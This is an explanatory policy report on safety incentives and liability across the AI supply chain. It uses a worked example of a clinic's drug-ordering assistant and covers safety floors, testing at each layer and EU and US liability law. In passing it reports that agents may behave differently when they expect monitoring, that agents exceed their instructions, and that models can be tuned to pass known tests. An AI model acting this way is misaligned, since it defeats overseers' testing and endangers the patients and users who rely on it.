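Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. An extra unit of safety then earns each company 0.5. The developer invests until the cost of a little more safety equals its share of the added revenue. This happens when 2β₀ = 0.5, so the developer stops at 0.25. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

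Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.4. This lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The developer then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost. The specialist's payoff falls to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
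|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues work through the pair of floors in the last row and a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone. The values in the single-floor rows come from applying their formulas to other floors. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A higher floor doesn't reduce safety, but under it the developer leaves almost all the work to the specialist, whose profit disappears.

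With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without rules. A promise could not have achieved this, because if the developer invested 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's payoff would drop to 0.125. Under the law, each company can count on the other to meet its floor. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

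They also prove that when costs take this form and the two companies share the revenue, some weak minimum safety standard for the specialist will backfire. A government that lightly regulates only the use of AI therefore risks giving labs a reason to do less on safety.

### What happens if the developer's share shrinks

The same formulas can show what might happen to safety if profit moves from labs to the layers above them. Laufer and colleagues do not work through this case, and the costs here are invented. Without rules, final safety is:

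β₁ = δr/2c₀ + (1 − δ)r/2c₁

Suppose r is 1 and the developer can add safety more cheaply than the specialist, with c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = 2. If they split the revenue equally, the developer contributes 0.5 and the specialist 0.125, for a total of 0.625. If the developer gets a tenth of the revenue instead, it contributes 0.1. The specialist then has more reason to invest and contributes 0.225, but the total drops to 0.325.

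This result depends on which company can add safety more cheaply. If their costs are equal, moving the revenue changes nothing. If the two costs are reversed, so that the specialist's is lower, the same move raises safety from 0.625 to 0.925. A lab can probably remove dangerous knowledge of viruses from a model more cheaply than anyone else, while the clinic's supplier can more cheaply get its assistant to check the date on a medication list. Shifting profit away from labs could therefore make prescriptions safer but biological weapons easier to build.

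The shift would also make weak rules on specialists less harmful. With an equal split and the original costs, floors between about 0.38 and 0.625 would backfire. After the developer's share falls to a tenth, only floors between 0.275 and 0.325 would backfire, because the developer has little effort left to withdraw.

Several assumptions limit how far these numbers apply to real companies. Buyers in the model pay for safety, but the victims of a weapon are rarely the lab's customers. If r were zero, neither company would invest in safety without a law. Real downstream developers can also remove safety, which the specialist in the model cannot do. The model also has only one developer. If another offered a similar AI model outside the law's reach, a strict floor on the first might send the specialist to the second.

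### What to test at each layer

The three layers need different tests, because a good result in one says little about the next.

| Layer | What to find out | Who can best run the test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether it can help with weapons or hacking, or escape control | The lab and outside evaluators | After a large gain in ability |
| Finished system | What this combination of model, harness, memory and permissions does | The downstream developer or platform | After a change of model, tool or permission |
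| Use | How often patients get the wrong drug | The clinic | Continuously |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out how to test for dangerous capabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers of models with systemic risk have to assess at least the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers have to test the model both alone and with tools and agent software, although a lab can't try every harness its customers will build.

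Tests of a finished system can also fail to predict how it will perform in use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that ran a small vending business. After Anthropic improved the system, it did much better in the company's own offices. With different customers at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A clinic therefore needs to keep counting errors after its supplier has finished testing.

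### When a new model needs a new test

Small updates are too frequent for a full test after each one, but if they were exempt, a supplier could avoid testing altogether by calling every change small. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for labs doesn't depend on what counts as a new model. A lab would report at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report any decision likely to greatly increase a model's abilities or add serious risk, whatever it called the change.

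Regular reports would not be enough for the clinic's assistant, because its router can change models overnight. The supplier could test several models in advance, each with the harness and permissions the clinic uses, and restrict the router to those. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would probably allow this. They require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which generally excludes changes the provider planned for in its first assessment.

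Adding another model to the list need not be expensive. Suppose the supplier keeps 300 old renewal requests, including some in which the doctor had stopped the drug, and runs each new model on them automatically. If a model handles all 300 correctly, the supplier can be about 95 per cent confident that the model's error rate on similar requests is below 1 per cent, because a model that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. The supplier would need a broader test before giving the assistant more authority, such as permission to order new drugs.

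The lab also has to tell its customers when it changes a hosted model. Williams and colleagues recommend clear version labels and suggested tests for modified models, as part of voluntary guidance.

### Who has the access to run the tests

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, taking into account any contracts they have had with the provider in the previous 12 months.

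The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal how officials are testing the model. This reduces the risk, raised by Curl and Rozenshtein, that developers will tune models to pass known tests without making them safer. But a model could still recognise that it is being tested. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't.

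The clinic's supplier has no comparable powers. Under the amended AI Act, a company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it as its provider. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But it does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system should not be adapted for high-risk uses. If the supplier adapts the system anyway, it takes on the provider's duties without any right to the access it needs to carry them out. Otherwise it has to find another model, and because labs compete, it has some chance of finding one whose developer will let it run the tests.

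## Who should be liable when several companies built the system?

A lab, a platform, a small software firm and a clinic all contributed to the assistant that ordered the wrong blood-pressure tablets. If the tablets injure the patient, a court has to decide which of them pays her. The award will also prevent further injuries only if the party that pays could have avoided the harm at a reasonable cost. That party can change when customers switch models.

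### How courts divide responsibility

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a check on the age of the medication list costs $500 a year and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a $100,000 injury. The expected benefit is $1,000, so a firm that skips the check is negligent. If the check cost $2,000, skipping it would be reasonable, and the patient would bear her own loss.

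A company is negligent only if it could have foreseen the harm, and lawyers disagree about how far this excuses companies that use AI. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable, because courts ask whether it could foresee the general kind of harm, and published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions. This is the stronger argument in the clinic's case, since a wrong renewal is an obvious risk of letting software order drugs.

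Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, this can differ little from negligence in cases about a product's design, because many courts ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole award from any of the responsible companies. Suppose a court awards the patient $100,000 and puts 60 per cent of the responsibility on the small firm, 30 per cent on the lab and 10 per cent on the clinic. If the small firm has no money and each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $40,000. Under joint and several liability she can collect the full $100,000 from the lab, which then has to try to recover the other parties' shares from them.

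The least-cost avoider principle helps decide who should ultimately pay. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting with developers and deployers for unpredictable failures such as invented facts, and with the user for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that joint and several liability along the whole chain may be appropriate. They also cite the medical AI scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who think neither the developer nor the hospital is exactly the least-cost avoider.

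### How the least-cost avoider can change

Suppose wrong orders cause an average loss of $10,000 a year at each clinic that uses an assistant like this one. All the numbers here are invented. The model's developer can halve the loss by spending $2 million a year on better training, or $2,000 per clinic if 1,000 clinics use the model. The platform can cut the loss by 40 per cent for $500 per clinic by recording when somebody last checked each medication list. The clinic, as deployer, can cut it by 30 per cent for $4,000 of staff time.

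| Measure | Yearly cost per clinic | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with 2,000 clinics | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Developer, with 1,000 clinics | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Developer, with 200 clinics | $10,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Platform | $500 | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| Clinic | $4,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |

With 1,000 clinics, the developer's and the platform's measures are each worth paying for, and the clinic's is not. The platform is the best single choice at that number, slightly ahead of the developer, but the developer would be the best if it had 2,000 clinics. With only 200, the developer's measure costs twice as much as it saves.

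Commoditization can cause that change even if nobody gets worse at safety. If 1,000 clinics divide evenly among five similar labs, each lab has 200 clinics and has to pay for its own training. Together the labs would spend $10 million to prevent $5 million of harm. They could avoid this by sharing the cost of one set of training examples. The problem also wouldn't arise with a measure whose cost rises with use, such as a classifier that checks every request, because a lab with fewer customers would pay less for it.

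Combined measures also save less than the sum of their separate savings. If each removes its percentage of whatever loss remains, the developer and the platform reduce $10,000 to $3,000 (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.6), saving $7,000 rather than $9,000. Once the platform has acted, the developer saves only another $3,000, so it needs at least 667 clinics to justify the training, compared with 400 if it acted alone.

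If the developer then drops out, the remaining loss at each clinic doubles from $3,000 to $6,000. The platform is still taking every precaution worth its cost, and the clinic's own check would now cost $4,000 and save only $1,800. Under a negligence rule, patients would bear the $6,000 loss because nobody has skipped a worthwhile precaution, while strict liability would make a company pay it.

Dividing the bill can also weaken a company's incentive to take precautions. If the three parties always split losses equally, a developer with 1,000 clinics that could prevent $5,000 in losses by spending $2,000 would save itself only a third of the $5,000, or $1,667. It would therefore skip a measure worth paying for. A court can avoid this by dividing the bill according to who skipped a worthwhile precaution.

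### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, updates EU product law for cases like this. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the Internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. A warning label does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

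| Party | Position under the Directive | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm that sells the assistant | Manufacturer, liable also for defective components it builds in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Lab | Component manufacturer, if a defect in its model made the assistant defective | The fault lay in the assistant's design |
| Platform that supplies memory and the pharmacy connection | Possibly a component manufacturer, if the small firm agreed to the integration | Its component was not defective |
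| Clinic | Usually not a manufacturer, but still subject to national negligence and medical law | It took reasonable care |

The patient could not sue over the medication list itself, because the Directive does not treat information as a product. She would have to argue that an assistant is defective if it orders drugs from a list nobody has checked. The lab would probably reply that this is a fault in the assistant's design. That defence would be much weaker if the model had ignored a clear note that the doctor had stopped the drug.

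The Directive deals well with one consequence of interchangeable models, because it keeps the seller responsible for later changes to software within its control. The small firm therefore can't escape liability by having its router switch models overnight. A lab that can still update its hosted model is in a similar position. The developer of an open-weight model has a better argument that it lost control when somebody downloaded the weights.

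A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Retraining a model to refuse less could meet both conditions, although it uses far too little computing to make the company a new model provider under the AI Act's guidelines. But the company might argue that the original developer had foreseen the change, as a careful developer would.

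Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so an injured person can still sue that firm. The exemption does not cover software supplied for a price or, in most cases, in exchange for personal data used for something other than improving the software. This distinction will be harder to apply to open-weight models. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes Kimi's weights but also sells access to the model, so a court could treat the free download as part of its business.

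The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the link is likely.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified after that date. National governments must write the Directive into national law by the same date, and some will be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft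 on 4 December. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so Austrian patients may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

The new national laws will also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differ on disclosure, compensation for non-material harm, and the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The last difference matters for AI because developers will often argue that nobody could have predicted a particular failure with the science available.

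### What the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. Companies can't claim at all. The attack on Hugging Face would fall almost entirely outside the Directive, because the victim was a company and OpenAI could argue that it had never put the prototype on the market or into service.

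A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over AI when a company was at fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, though parts of it are not yet in force. The AI Act mostly sets requirements for companies and lets authorities fine them, so it is a poor substitute for liability rules when a victim needs compensation.

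Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Such a rule would apply based on what a model can do, so it would cover a lab even before it had any customers.

### What the North American cases show

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most useful American case on liability between layers. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the service's design had made him dependent on a chatbot. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology and computing power and helped build its model into the service. Google said it had not created or managed any part of the app.

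In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the manufacturer of a component and for allegedly assisting Character.AI's wrongdoing. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not find that either company had caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case went to trial.

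The ruling against Google depended on its alleged involvement in the finished product, so it doesn't make every lab liable for every app built on its model. A lab that only sold the clinic's supplier standard access to its model would be harder to sue than one whose engineers had helped design the assistant.

The cases against OpenAI raise fewer questions about which layer is liable, because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in a court filing that Adam had broken its terms of use. OpenAI has said publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which may help claimants show that it knew of the risk. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more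 than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups. Much of the states' case concerns what OpenAI told the public. A similar claim would be harder to bring against a lab whose model ran unnamed inside another company's product, because consumers would have relied on that company's promises.

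California's suit of 16 November concerns a system that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, so OpenAI can't blame a customer's settings. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack supports some of the facts underlying these allegations.

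In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The supplier of an AI system may therefore have to pay as well as the company that deploys it.

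### How liability misses its target

Contracts can set in advance who bears a loss. JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Directive doesn't change this because it doesn't cover lost money. Business contracts can also contain indemnities, which are promises by one company to repay another for claims against it. For example, a lab could require the clinic's supplier to repay it for whatever the patient wins from the lab.

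The Product Liability Directive forbids contracts that limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, but it mostly lets companies decide how to divide the cost of compensation among themselves. It does protect small software makers if the manufacturers using their software have agreed not to recover compensation from them. This helps small firms that supply components to large ones, but not the clinic's supplier, which builds a large lab's model into its own product.

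If models are interchangeable, the small firm can leave a lab that insists on being indemnified, and labs might compete to offer indemnities to their customers. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to protect some business customers against copyright claims. A promise to cover injured patients would be more expensive, but it would show that a lab trusted its model in medical work.

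An indemnity is worth only what the company behind it can pay, and the same limit weakens liability in general. Suppose a firm with $100,000 faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the firm expects to pay only $1,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It would refuse to spend $10,000 on a measure that removed the risk.

Larger firms can have this problem too. Futurism (2026) reported that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. In December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and Character.AI says the service will keep running. Such a sale usually leaves most old claims with the bankrupt company, so a product can survive while the people it harmed compete with other creditors for what remains. This is one reason the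 claim against Google mattered to the families.

A developer may also be abroad or anonymous. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive lets an injured person sue its importer or its representative in the EU. These rules fit physical goods better than model weights that anybody can download. If the clinic's supplier builds a foreign open-weight model into its assistant, the patient can sue the supplier. If a hobbyist downloads the model and is hurt by following its advice, there may be no importer or anyone else in the EU to pay.

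Platforms in the United States have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. An app store can use it to resist claims over what an app contains. A company whose own chatbot generated the harmful reply has a weaker case, because nobody else wrote the reply. Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, and Judge Conway was not prepared to decide at that stage that the output was speech.

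The EU gives online marketplaces conditional protection from liability. A marketplace can become liable if it makes an average consumer think that it, or a trader it controls, supplies the product, and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. An app store can usually avoid paying by keeping good records of its sellers, but those records help the patient only if the seller has money.

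### Insurance, joint liability and logs

A government could require companies to carry insurance before they sell AI for medical work, as it does for drivers. The small firm in the earlier example would then pay premiums close to the $50,000 expected loss, and a $10,000 safety measure that removed the risk would save it money. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of a penalty deters people far more than its severity, and a premium is certain because the firm must pay it every year.

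Insurers would need reliable information about which measures work, and AI makes their losses unusually hard to spread. If 1,000 clinics each lose an average of $10,000 a year and their errors are unrelated, an insurer pays roughly $10 million every year. If all the clinics use one model with a flaw that appears once in ten years, the insurer may pay nothing for nine years and $100 million in the tenth. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs ten times as much money ready in a bad year. A market with several different models reduces this risk, provided they don't share the same flaw.

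Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they have no way to manage or insure the risk. That would be a reason to require insurance only for some agents at first, such as those that can order drugs. Governments can also set up funds to compensate victims when the defendant is bankrupt. The Directive allows this, preferably without public money.

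No insurance fund could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic or a widespread attack on power grids. International agreements on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and require the operator to hold insurance or other funds. A similar AI rule could make the lab that trained the model liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault, but suppliers and deployers would have less reason to be careful. The rule would also fail if the lab were beyond the reach of the courts.

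Joint liability works better for ordinary injuries, where a lab can afford the award even if the clinic's supplier can't. It might raise the price of the lab's model and push customers towards a cheaper one from a developer that courts can't reach. But a supplier liable for the whole assistant would have nobody to share the damages with if the cheaper model failed. It would therefore have a financial reason to choose a lab that a court can reach, much as carmakers had reason to vet the makers of their parts. A supplier that can't pay claims doesn't have that reason, so joint liability works best with compulsory insurance.

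Assigning liability after an injury requires records of which model answered, what the harness sent it, what it retrieved from memory and whether a doctor approved the order. A router can send two messages from the same patient to different companies within a minute, so without logs the patient may not know which lab to sue. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function the law requires, which makes the patient's case easier.
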